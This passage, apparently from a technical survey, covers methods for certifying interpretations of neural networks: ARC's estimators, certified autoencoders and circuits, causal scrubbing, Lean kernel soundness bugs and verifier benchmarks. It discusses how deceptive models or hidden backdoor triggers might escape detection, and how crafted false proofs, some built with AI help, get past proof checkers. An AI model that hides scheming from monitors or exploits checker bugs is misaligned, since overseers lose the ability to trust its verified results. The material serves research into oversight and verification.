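An estimator has no equivalent of soundness. For the logic circuit, the estimated chance of TRUE went from 50% to 75%, then 78% and finally 100%. The first three figures were reasonable guesses from what the explanation contained at the time, but they were wrong. ARC calls such conclusions defeasible, meaning that finding more structure can overturn them, and it hopes to make them robust by searching thoroughly for structure. Confidence in an estimate therefore depends on how good the search was, which can't be judged from the estimate alone.

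ARC expects such a search to succeed because of a principle it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. By the same argument, if a network's accuracy were far from its estimate, some structure would account for the gap. But the existence of a reason doesn't imply that a search could find it with a realistic amount of computation.

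A false explanation also does more damage here than in a proof. In the study of networks that combine rearrangements, the checker bounded the difference between the explanation and the real weights, so a bad explanation could only weaken the result. ARC does not require its estimator to verify the explanation. In its example, a training procedure tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracked the training could report this but would have no short way to demonstrate it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without verifying it.

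ARC considered a version in which the estimator can verify the explanations it reads. That would multiply the computing time by roughly the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible. ARC relies instead on a guarantee that estimates are accurate on average over training runs, provided that the algorithm producing the explanations is a good one. That algorithm is therefore part of the trusted base. An explanation from an unknown or hostile source could push the estimate up or down, so anyone who relies on the estimate has to trust the explanation's supplier, which proof-carrying code was designed to make unnecessary.

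### Why the explanation has to grow during training

Some structure in a network may be impossible to find from its finished weights alone. Suppose a network behaves well except when its input contains a secret code, and someone has scrambled the weights to hide the code. Running the network would almost never reveal it. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation can scramble any program so that it gives the same outputs, but nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from reading it than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an estimator that had only those weights would fail, however thoroughly it searched them. ARC presents this as a worst case, and its argument doesn't depend on ordinary training scrambling weights this way.

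ARC proposes building the explanation while the network trains. Training starts from random weights, which have no learned structure to explain, and changes them in small steps. A second algorithm would track each step, with access to the same data and random choices, and add any new structure to the explanation as it appeared. ARC conjectures that for every training procedure there is an explaining procedure that takes about as much compute to run. If so, producing explanations would about double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers a minor drawback if it avoids catastrophe.

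Watching training should also keep the explanation up to date with what the model learns. Suppose a model discovers that a chemical which improves refrigerators would also destroy the ozone layer. The explanation would gain this fact at the same time, so an estimate of the risk of catastrophe could take it into account even if no person knew it. However, an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not carry out this plan.

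### What works and what is still a hope

Estimators exist for wide random MLPs and a few other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three of the other problems, including the chance that a random point falls on the right side of several random boundaries and the chance that random TRUE/FALSE settings satisfy a list of random conditions. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on its MLP estimator, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Because the MLP estimates change smoothly with the weights, Wu and colleagues used them to train a small network to imitate another without sampling inputs, although this did not beat ordinary training.

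All of these concern random objects, so the explanation can be empty. A trained network is harder because its behaviour may depend on high-order relationships that the estimator drops. Suppose three signals are each +1 or −1, where the first two are independent coin flips and the third is their product. Every average and every covariance is zero, so an estimator that tracks only two orders treats the signals as unrelated and estimates the chance that all three are +1 as 1/8. The true chance is 1/4, because the third signal is +1 whenever the other two are. Only a third-order cumulant reveals this link, and if there were twenty signals with the last the product of the others, only a twentieth-order cumulant would. Tracking every relationship of that order would be infeasible, so the explanation would have to identify the one that matters.

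ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after each step of training, and ARC doesn't have one. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. In *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, ARC offered a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as test cases, and wrote that it did not think the field was close to fully understanding them. Later that year Christiano (2026), who was returning as executive director, told a reader of *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks".

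The rest of the plan depends on that missing step. ARC would estimate the probability of a catastrophe and then train the model to lower the estimate. This would also require a way to handle real-world inputs and a formal definition of what the model should do.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is even further from working. It rests on the hope that an explanation of why a model usually does well would also reveal when the model does well on some input for a different reason. For example, a security system might normally get good reports because nothing is missing, but then get one because someone tampered with the cameras. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. The researcher could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. ARC has mostly set it aside.

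### Objections from a former ARC researcher

In 2025 a researcher who had worked at ARC until that January published a long critique of its agenda and estimated that its full ambitions had about a 0% chance of succeeding. One objection was that the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about grids of +1s and −1s, was an awkward case for the no-coincidence principle, because mathematicians overwhelmingly believed it but ARC could find no simple argument for it.

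The main objection was about facts that a network absorbs from its training data. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the text it learned from did. The reasons lie in American political history and can't be found by studying the weights, so an explanation has to take some facts as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, it explains nothing that matters for safety, because a deceptive model would fit that description too. The critic saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

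A related worry was wasted effort. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations could spend its budget deriving Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and run out before it reached anything deceptive in the model. The critic also pointed out that a company might adjust an existing model instead of training a new one, and then nobody would have watched the original training.

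ARC argued in an early reply that training already separates facts worth memorising from facts worth deriving without hand-written rules, so a search for explanations could learn to do the same. The critic answered that training does this only because it improves performance, whereas an explanation has to expose a model's scheming even when doing so doesn't help explain the model's performance. One ARC researcher then agreed that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of absorbed facts, but preferred to work on explanations first and return to the problem once they existed.

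In 2026 ARC took the firmer position that an explanation must derive everything that follows from computation alone, including facts it had previously been willing to take as given, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns". An explanation may now assume only facts about data from the outside world, and ARC would prefer the simplest of these. A method with this preference could adopt "Obama follows Barack", which takes very little to state, but not "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also dropped the idea of rationing effort between questions. A model with a trillion weights would get a single explanation of about that size, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computing time on them.

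This removes the most obvious way to cheat, because good behaviour can no longer be assumed without explanation. No one has tested whether a working method could keep facts about the world separate from facts about the model. ARC says it could test this quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, but it can't yet explain even the smallest trained networks in those settings.

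Readers of *Returning to ARC* asked what an estimate would reveal and why a model would not learn to fool the explainer. Christiano replied that the system would report a lower chance of winning in games where a chess program had stopped trying, but would never report that it had stopped trying. If people suspected a model of plotting, they could ask how likely an investigation would be to turn up something terrible, and the estimate should jump when the plot begins. The estimate would miss a plot that no investigation could uncover.

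A deceptive model can match a well-behaved one on every training input, so a score based on how the model computes its answers could distinguish them where a score based on behaviour can't. This assumes that the explanation captures the deception, which ARC has yet to achieve. Christiano put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

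## Certifying that a simpler network stands in for the model

Compact proofs and ARC's estimators work on a network's own weights, but researchers derive most published interpretations of language models from a replacement network that imitates the model. The accuracy of these explanations depends on how well the replacement imitates the original, so several groups have tried to certify how close the match is.

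### Reading features off a replacement

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer adds to this list first through attention and then through an MLP, which processes each position separately. People can often interpret attention from the positions it draws on. MLPs are harder to interpret because a single unit may respond to many unrelated things.

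One common replacement, the sparse autoencoder, turns the residual stream at one layer into a much longer list of features, then rebuilds the original numbers from those features. Training pushes most features to zero on any given input. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 numbers, while an autoencoder that OpenAI trained for it has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time in one of the middle layers. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

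A transcoder has the same design as an autoencoder but imitates the MLP, so it receives the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that autoencoders show which features are present before and after an MLP, but the effect of one feature on another through the MLP depends on the particular input. With a transcoder, researchers can compute part of that effect from the weights alone.

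### Features that change under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff tested whether rewording a sentence changes the features. They used replacement networks for models from five families and picked a word with many meanings in each test sentence. They then changed the text before that word by swapping one word for a synonym, swapping every content word, or having a language model rephrase the text. For each sentence, they drew a box around the internal signals that the paraphrases produced and searched it for the point that most changed the twenty strongest features.

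Overlap is the number of features on both top-twenty lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 14 features score 14/26, or 0.54. The table gives the overlap at the worst point found, averaged over layers.

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
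| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

One example sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, such as mould growth and molecular biology. At the worst point in the box for one-word changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety auditor who relied on those features to flag the request would have missed it. But the search ran over internal signals rather than sentences, so this point may not correspond to any real sentence.

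Stable features are not enough either, because a replacement whose features never changed would get a perfect score whatever the model did. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the difference between the replacement and the model.

### Delta-equivalence

A transcoder T is δ-equivalent to an MLP on a region of signals if, for every signal h in the region and every output coordinate i,

|MLP(h)ᵢ − T(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ.

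An autoencoder should return its input, so h replaces MLP(h) in this case. A δ of zero would mean a perfect copy. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small" but set no threshold.

To prove a bound, they join the two networks into one difference network, which feeds the same signal to both and subtracts one output from the other. A network verifier tries to prove that no signal in the box makes any output of the difference network larger than δ. It goes through the network step by step and computes a set that must contain every possible output, rather than testing signals one at a time. Linear steps add no error. The verifier approximates each non-linear step with a straight line plus a margin wide enough to cover the curve.

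An invented example with a single input number shows why the resulting bounds are loose. Let the MLP be r(x), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the transcoder return 0.8 × r(x). For x between −1 and 1, the two never differ by more than 0.2. The verifier bounds r(x) by 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25 and the transcoder by 0.4x + 0.2 ± 0.2. Subtracting gives 0.1x + 0.05 ± 0.45, so the verifier can prove a δ of 0.6. This bound is valid but three times too large, because the calculation allows the two errors to have opposite signs, although they always have the same sign. Splitting the range at zero would give exactly 0.2, since r(x) is straight on each side, but a real replacement has thousands of such bends.

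A search program looks for the smallest δ the verifier can prove. It starts at 100, halves δ after each success and doubles it after each failure. Once the verifier has proved one δ and failed on another, the program tries their geometric mean. It stops after at most 12 attempts. A failure may mean only that the verifier ran out of time, so Ladner and Althoff also run an attack that looks for the signal on which the two networks differ most. The true worst case lies between the largest difference the attack finds and the smallest δ the verifier proves. The median time on a laptop was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer.

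### How close the replacements are

Ladner and Althoff proved a δ below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2. They saw the model's own signals differ by about that much when the input changed, so even here the error could be as large as the changes an auditor would want to read. The proven δ grew in later layers, until they doubted that anyone could interpret the features meaningfully. A weak verifier can't fully explain this growth, because the differences found by the attack also grew. GPT-2's transcoders generally did worse than its autoencoders, which have the easier task of reconstructing their own input.

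The gap also widened with depth in the other models, but there the verifier's results were less conclusive. Llama's autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features, which can vary across the box. Under full rephrasing, there were 131,037 features, out of 131,072, that the verifier could not classify as kept or dropped. At layer 1, the attack found a median difference of 0.19, while the median certified bound was 1.9.

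A different certificate gave nearly the opposite result about depth. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the signal at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model as usual and measured how well it predicted the next token. From sampled text they derived an upper limit on the original model's average surprise at the next token. The limit is the sum of the surprise measured with the reconstruction in place, the change in surprise that the reconstruction causes, an allowance for features that never appeared in an earlier calibration sample, and a statistical margin. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, 10,000 samples gave a limit of 7.9 bits, compared with 17.0 bits for guessing uniformly at random. At layers 4 to 16, no amount of data could bring the limit below 17.0. With the layer 4 reconstruction, the model's top prediction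 matched the original's less than 1% of the time.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the average error in the final prediction, while Ladner and Althoff measure the worst-case error in the signal itself. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate, an early error therefore counts for more if later layers amplify it, as they found Llama's do. In GPT-2, the choice of layer made little difference to their certificate. Ladner and Althoff's δ is an absolute number, so a layer with larger signals can have a larger δ even if its replacement is proportionally just as good.

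A large difference in signals also need not affect behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that an MLP with most of its units removed, plus a small trained correction, matched the original model's predictions better than a transcoder did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output substantially worse. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore has no bearing on the model's behaviour. Because δ doesn't separate differences that affect behaviour from those that don't, it can overstate how badly a replacement misrepresents the model's behaviour. It could also understate this if later layers are sensitive to a small difference.

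### Training a replacement to pass

Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the error set computed by the verifier. This cut the median certified δ by about 90%, to about 50, which is still large compared with less than 1 at layer 1 before any retraining. The autoencoder also became sparser, with about 14 active features per input instead of 74, though it reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less well.

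The effect of this training depends on the size of the box. When every signal could move by up to 0.1 in each coordinate, training reduced the median δ from 320 to 95. With movements of up to 0.01, it raised δ from 11 to 30. With movements of up to 0.5, the median was above 18,000 even after training.

The features themselves hardly became more stable. To certify that a feature stays in the top twenty, the program computes the lowest value it can take in the box and checks that fewer than twenty other features could reach that value. After retraining, only two or three of the top twenty passed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changes its predicted next token on 21% of the smallest paraphrases. If a synonym changes the model's output, it should also change the output of a faithful replacement. Their explanation is plausible, but the test is also pessimistic because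 it assumes that all the other features can reach their highest values at once. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Boxes built one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases through the model and drew a separate box around the signals recorded at each layer. The proof covers everything inside each box, including combinations of values that no sentence would produce, but a new paraphrase might produce a signal outside it. Ideally, the guarantee would follow a set of sentences through every layer, but they can't yet do this because the verifier's margins accumulate until the set is too large to be useful.

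They propose to link the layers by proving that every signal in one layer's box leads to a signal in the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small for that. Larger boxes would give looser bounds, so they suggest retraining the model itself to be less sensitive. They used Lean to check the steps they added to the method, but the guarantee still relies on the verifier, which may have bugs.

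### Certified circuits

Another approach is to keep part of the original network instead of training a replacement. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to account for some behaviour, like the few connections in OpenAI's model that match quotation marks. To test a circuit, researchers fix the values of all the other components, which is called patching, and compare the circuit's output with the whole network's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) places a copy of the circuit beside the network, much like a difference network, so that a verifier can compare their outputs.

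They prove three kinds of guarantee. Input robustness means that, with the other components fixed at set values such as zero, the circuit stays within a tolerance of the network on every input in a region. Patching robustness means that the circuit stays within the tolerance when the other components take any values that some input in a region could produce. Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts, and it comes in four strengths.

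Their example network has six parts and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines the parts' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 both output x₁, parts 4 and 5 both output x₁ XOR x₂, and part 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

| Strength | Requirement | Example circuit |
|---|---|---|
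| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

The usual way to find a circuit is to start with the whole network and try removing each part in turn, leaving it out if the remaining circuit still passes the check. This can stop at a circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3 when removing 2 or 3 alone makes it fail but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this method reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail.

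Requiring both kinds of robustness ensures this if the patching region includes the input region and any mixture of patched values is allowed, even values from different inputs. Putting a part back into the circuit then only restores its real value, which was already among the patched values the verifier had checked. Allowing any mixture is a demanding condition, because the parts of a trained network rarely vary independently.

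The experiments used small image networks. Each circuit had to explain three images and every input within a small distance of them. For comparison, the team ran the same removal procedure but tested agreement only on the three images.

| Task | Parts in the network | Average size, tested on three images | Of these, share that hold over the region | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
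|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway position | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all hold over the region, because the procedure removes a part only after the verifier has proved that the rest still agrees with the network. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the extra computing time. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling, though, because a more careful sampler would also have tried images near the original three. In the patching tests, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages held up over the whole region.

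These results depend on the regions being small. The table's figures for the digit network are for pixel changes of up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the certified circuits kept almost the entire network, about 29 of the 31 neurons on average. In their main tests, the tolerance also applied only to the output score of the correct answer, so a certified circuit could still choose a different answer from the network. The networks have at most 72 parts at the level examined, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

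A guarantee about something else is already available for GPT-2. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a problem that earlier researchers had documented, which is that replacing a few of the examples used to find a circuit can produce a very different circuit. Their method deletes examples at random, runs any existing search for circuits on what remains and repeats this many times. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and it stays out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the certified decisions stay the same under any r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

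r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ and p both at 0.9, r is 4. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs. The method works on larger models because it only has to rerun the search, not analyse the network. The certified circuits used up to 80% fewer components than the uncertified ones. But the certificate covers only the circuit's stability, so a search that made the same mistake on nearly every subset of examples would produce a stable but wrong circuit.

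### Testing by intervention

Researchers were testing explanations by ablation long before these certificates existed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned this into a general, automatic procedure. Redwood wanted an equivalent of automated software tests, so that checking an explanation would depend less on the researchers' own judgement.

The user writes the explanation as a diagram of simple calculations and says which part of the model carries out each one. Suppose the user claims that part A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, and that the third number doesn't matter. For an input starting with 5, a program may replace A's output with its output on an input starting with 8, since both pass the check. It may also replace the third number with any other. The program makes as many swaps as the explanation allows, over many random inputs, and compares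 the model's average performance with and without them. If the explanation is right, the two averages should be about equal.

Causal scrubbing substitutes values from randomly chosen inputs, whereas pessimal ablation substitutes the most harmful values. This makes causal scrubbing much easier to run, but it proves nothing about inputs or swaps it didn't try. Redwood acknowledged that the method could not eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. An explanation in which every detail of the model is important would also pass easily, because it would allow no swaps.

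*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which even unlimited sampling doesn't expose a false explanation. A model is meant to add up a list of numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false explanation says that the model ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it with 1 or −1 at random. Half the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4. The average is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score. Looking at each input separately would have revealed the problem.

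Even that would not distinguish two explanations that give the same answers by different methods. A model that sorts a list may use any of several algorithms, and causal scrubbing can't show which one if the explanation is only "this part sorts the list".

Geiger (2025) later described causal scrubbing, patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in the common language of causal abstraction, a broader theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. Other automatic tests now intervene on a model's input. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and observing what changes. Other agents then tried to predict the results of these experiments, and those with tools for reading the model's internal activity did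 no better than those that only read the transcript.

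## Bugs in proof checkers and network verifiers

The guarantees about replacement networks and circuits depend on a network verifier, and anyone who wanted more certainty about a written argument such as Q would use a proof assistant. Both kinds of program have accepted false claims. Proof assistants are better protected because their designers assumed from the start that most of the software would contain mistakes.

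### A small kernel inside a large program

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that people use a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq.

Most of a proof assistant helps people find proofs. Slides from Lean (2026), for example, describe Lean's grind command as a virtual whiteboard where several solvers write down facts and merge equivalent ones. The design doesn't require trusting programs like this, because each has to produce a proof term, a record of every logical step, which the kernel then accepts or rejects.

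Suppose a term is meant to prove that 12 is divisible by 3. It combines a theorem ("if the digits of a number add up to a multiple of 3, the number is divisible by 3") with a proof that 1 + 2 is a multiple of 3. However the term was found, the kernel checks that the other proof establishes exactly the theorem's condition for 12, and that the theorem's conclusion for 12 is exactly the statement to be proved.

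This design catches mistakes. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 describe a bug that made grind treat two ways of writing the same value as different values. In one case grind produced an incorrect proof, and the kernel rejected it.

The kernel has no similar safeguard. Its worst possible failure is to accept a proof of False, the name proof assistants give to a statement that is false by definition, because every claim then becomes provable. Suppose someone has proved both that 0 = 1 and that 0 ≠ 1. Since 0 = 1, the statement "0 = 1 or this network is 99% accurate" holds, because an "or" needs only one true half. But 0 ≠ 1, so the other half must be true, and the network is 99% accurate. The same steps would prove that the network is never right.

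A kernel bug doesn't make earlier theorems false or invalidate proofs that never run the faulty code. People rarely write a proof that triggers such a bug by accident, so the danger comes from proofs that a person or an AI system has built to exploit it.

Lean needs a further precaution because it is also a programming language. A file of proofs can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean reads the file and can build proof terms. A malicious metaprogram could alter Lean's memory, including the kernel's, so that Lean reports success for a proof it never checked. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends the tool Comparator for proofs from a source that might be dishonest. A trusted person supplies the theorem statement. Comparator builds the submitted file in a sandbox, which keeps the file's code from affecting the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data.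 It then compares the theorem with the trusted statement, looks for axioms (statements assumed without proof) that the user hasn't allowed, and checks the proof with a kernel running as a separate process.

### The record of 2026

In March 2026, experts guiding Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found seven proofs of False in Rocq. They found none in Lean's official kernel but found some in kernels that other programmers had written for Lean.

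On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel normally checks that a finished definition contains no placeholder variables left over from its construction, but it skipped this check for opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. According to Lean's release notes from that day, a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to prove any theorem, but only while running in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator.

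Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. The official kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did a copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust.

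*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), traces the bug to data types that contain themselves through another type, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for such a definition. If the outer type took an argument that none of its contents used, the argument disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. A malformed argument could therefore make the kernel accept a proof of False.

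Nanoda did check that position, but it had a different bug, which was that it didn't verify the name of a record's type when an expression extracted a field from the record. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation for the timing, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

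On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. A public security record, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10 for severity and lists every version of Lean before the fix as affected, so the flaw was already in the official kernel in March, when the search with Claude found nothing there. The record also notes that the false proof depended on no axioms, so a user who had Lean list the proof's assumptions would have seen nothing wrong. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 warn that a proof could exploit the bug even when checked with Comparator on its own, since the malformed definition survived the export.

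More bugs followed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's internal models later produced working exploits. The table lists some of the flaws that could lead to false proofs, as de Moura and Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe them.

| Fix released | What went wrong | Result with independent kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The kernel left an argument of some data types unchecked | Older copies of nanoda accepted the false proof; current ones rejected it |
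| 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise that some types might be propositions | Nanoda rejected the exploit |
| 21 August | The kernel chained earlier comparisons together and treated two expressions as equal that it would not have matched directly | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
| 21 August | The kernel answered "not a proposition" for some malformed expressions instead of rejecting them | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
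| 21 August | A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Nanoda was unaffected |
| 21 August | Older versions of an outside arithmetic library could give wrong answers in rare cases | Kernels that don't use the library reject the results |

The comparison bug shows how a sound rule can become unsound. The kernel's equality test never matches two unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to match equal ones. To save time, the kernel kept a record of successful tests. If A had matched B and B had matched C, it treated A and C as matching, even when a direct test of A against C would have failed. The result of a test therefore depended on which tests the kernel had run before, and a carefully arranged series of definitions could exploit this inconsistency to prove False. The developers replaced the record with one that stores only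 the exact pairs tested.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a flaw in Lean, outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate a function by applying its logical definition step by step, or by compiling it and running the result, which is much faster. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two methods gave different answers when given an extremely distant position. The logical definition returned an empty text, and the compiled code returned the whole text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the company turned this contradiction into a very short "proof" of the theorem, whose real formalisation took 13 million lines of Lean. A fix for the memory error was ready about 90 minutes after the report, and Lean's developers merged it within about three hours. Another developer removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

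Unlike the Collatz disproof, this one left a visible trace. A proof that uses compiled code depends on an extra axiom, which in effect states that the compiled code gave the right answer, and Lean lists that axiom on request. The axiom will be hard to avoid in proofs about neural networks. The cubic proof for the Max-of-K networks takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations for a network with very few weights. Evaluating a computation inside a kernel is far slower than running compiled code, so the obvious shortcut is to trust the compiler.

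These flaws matter much less for proofs that nobody designed to exploit a bug. Most of them required a metaprogram that deliberately sent malformed input to the kernel, and Lean's front end rejects such input when people write proofs in the normal way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses how much weight a Lean check deserves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. The post argues that having Lean code doesn't guarantee a paper is correct, but that soundness bugs don't make the code worthless. It recommends tests to run before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and notes that nobody has systematically run them on OpenAI's papers.

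### Network verifiers have no kernel

A network verifier usually returns a verdict without a proof term. It computes its bounds through long calculations spread across the program, often using outside solvers, so an error almost anywhere can produce a false certificate.

One such error affected a 2023 international competition for network verifiers. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN had contributed a set of problems about vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. No competitor found a counterexample to any of the properties, and a rival verifier, Marabou, reported that it had verified all of them. Marabou's result turned out to be unsound, which *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) attributes to problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on.

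The competition had no direct way to detect this, because it checks the tools against each other. If one tool verifies a property and another finds a counterexample, the verification claim is wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, the competition can't distinguish a correct result from an unsound one. This is most likely on hard problems, where a better verifier would also be the only one to succeed.

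Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark in which they know the right answer because they planted it. Each problem takes a small network, a random input x₀ with a label y, and a box of inputs around x₀ in which no number differs from x₀ by more than ε. The property to verify is that, for every x in the box,

f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every other label i,

where f_y(x) is the network's score for label y. In words, the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. For half of the problems, the team picked a point in the box and trained the network to get it wrong. A verifier that reports such a property as verified must have a bug.

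The planted point has to be hard to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, and if it succeeds, they never reach the code that the benchmark is meant to test. The team therefore trained each network to give the wrong label at the planted point by only a tiny margin, because a large margin would make the point easier to find. They also trained it to give the right label at every point that an attack could find elsewhere in the box. The attack starts from random points and steps towards inputs where the network's confidence in the right label is lower. These two goals conflict, and correcting the label at one point often made it wrong at another, so the training used the points found in the latest 300 rounds instead of only the newest.

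Every coordinate of a planted point differs from x₀ by at least 98% of the allowed amount, so the point lies close to a corner of the box. A box with 75 inputs has 2⁷⁵ corners, too many to try. The area of wrong answers around each planted point is also very small. In one of the two networks the team examined, the box extended 0.5 in each direction, but moving a planted point by about 0.00026 was enough on average to restore the right label.

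After training, the team ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks failed to find. That left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks of nine designs. The networks also came with ordinary problems that had no planted counterexample, so that a verifier couldn't pass the test by rejecting everything.

The team ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two search strategies each, and Marabou in the versions its developers entered in the 2023 and 2024 competitions. The table lists every network on which a verifier made a false claim, and how many hidden counterexamples the verifier missed while reporting success.

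| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
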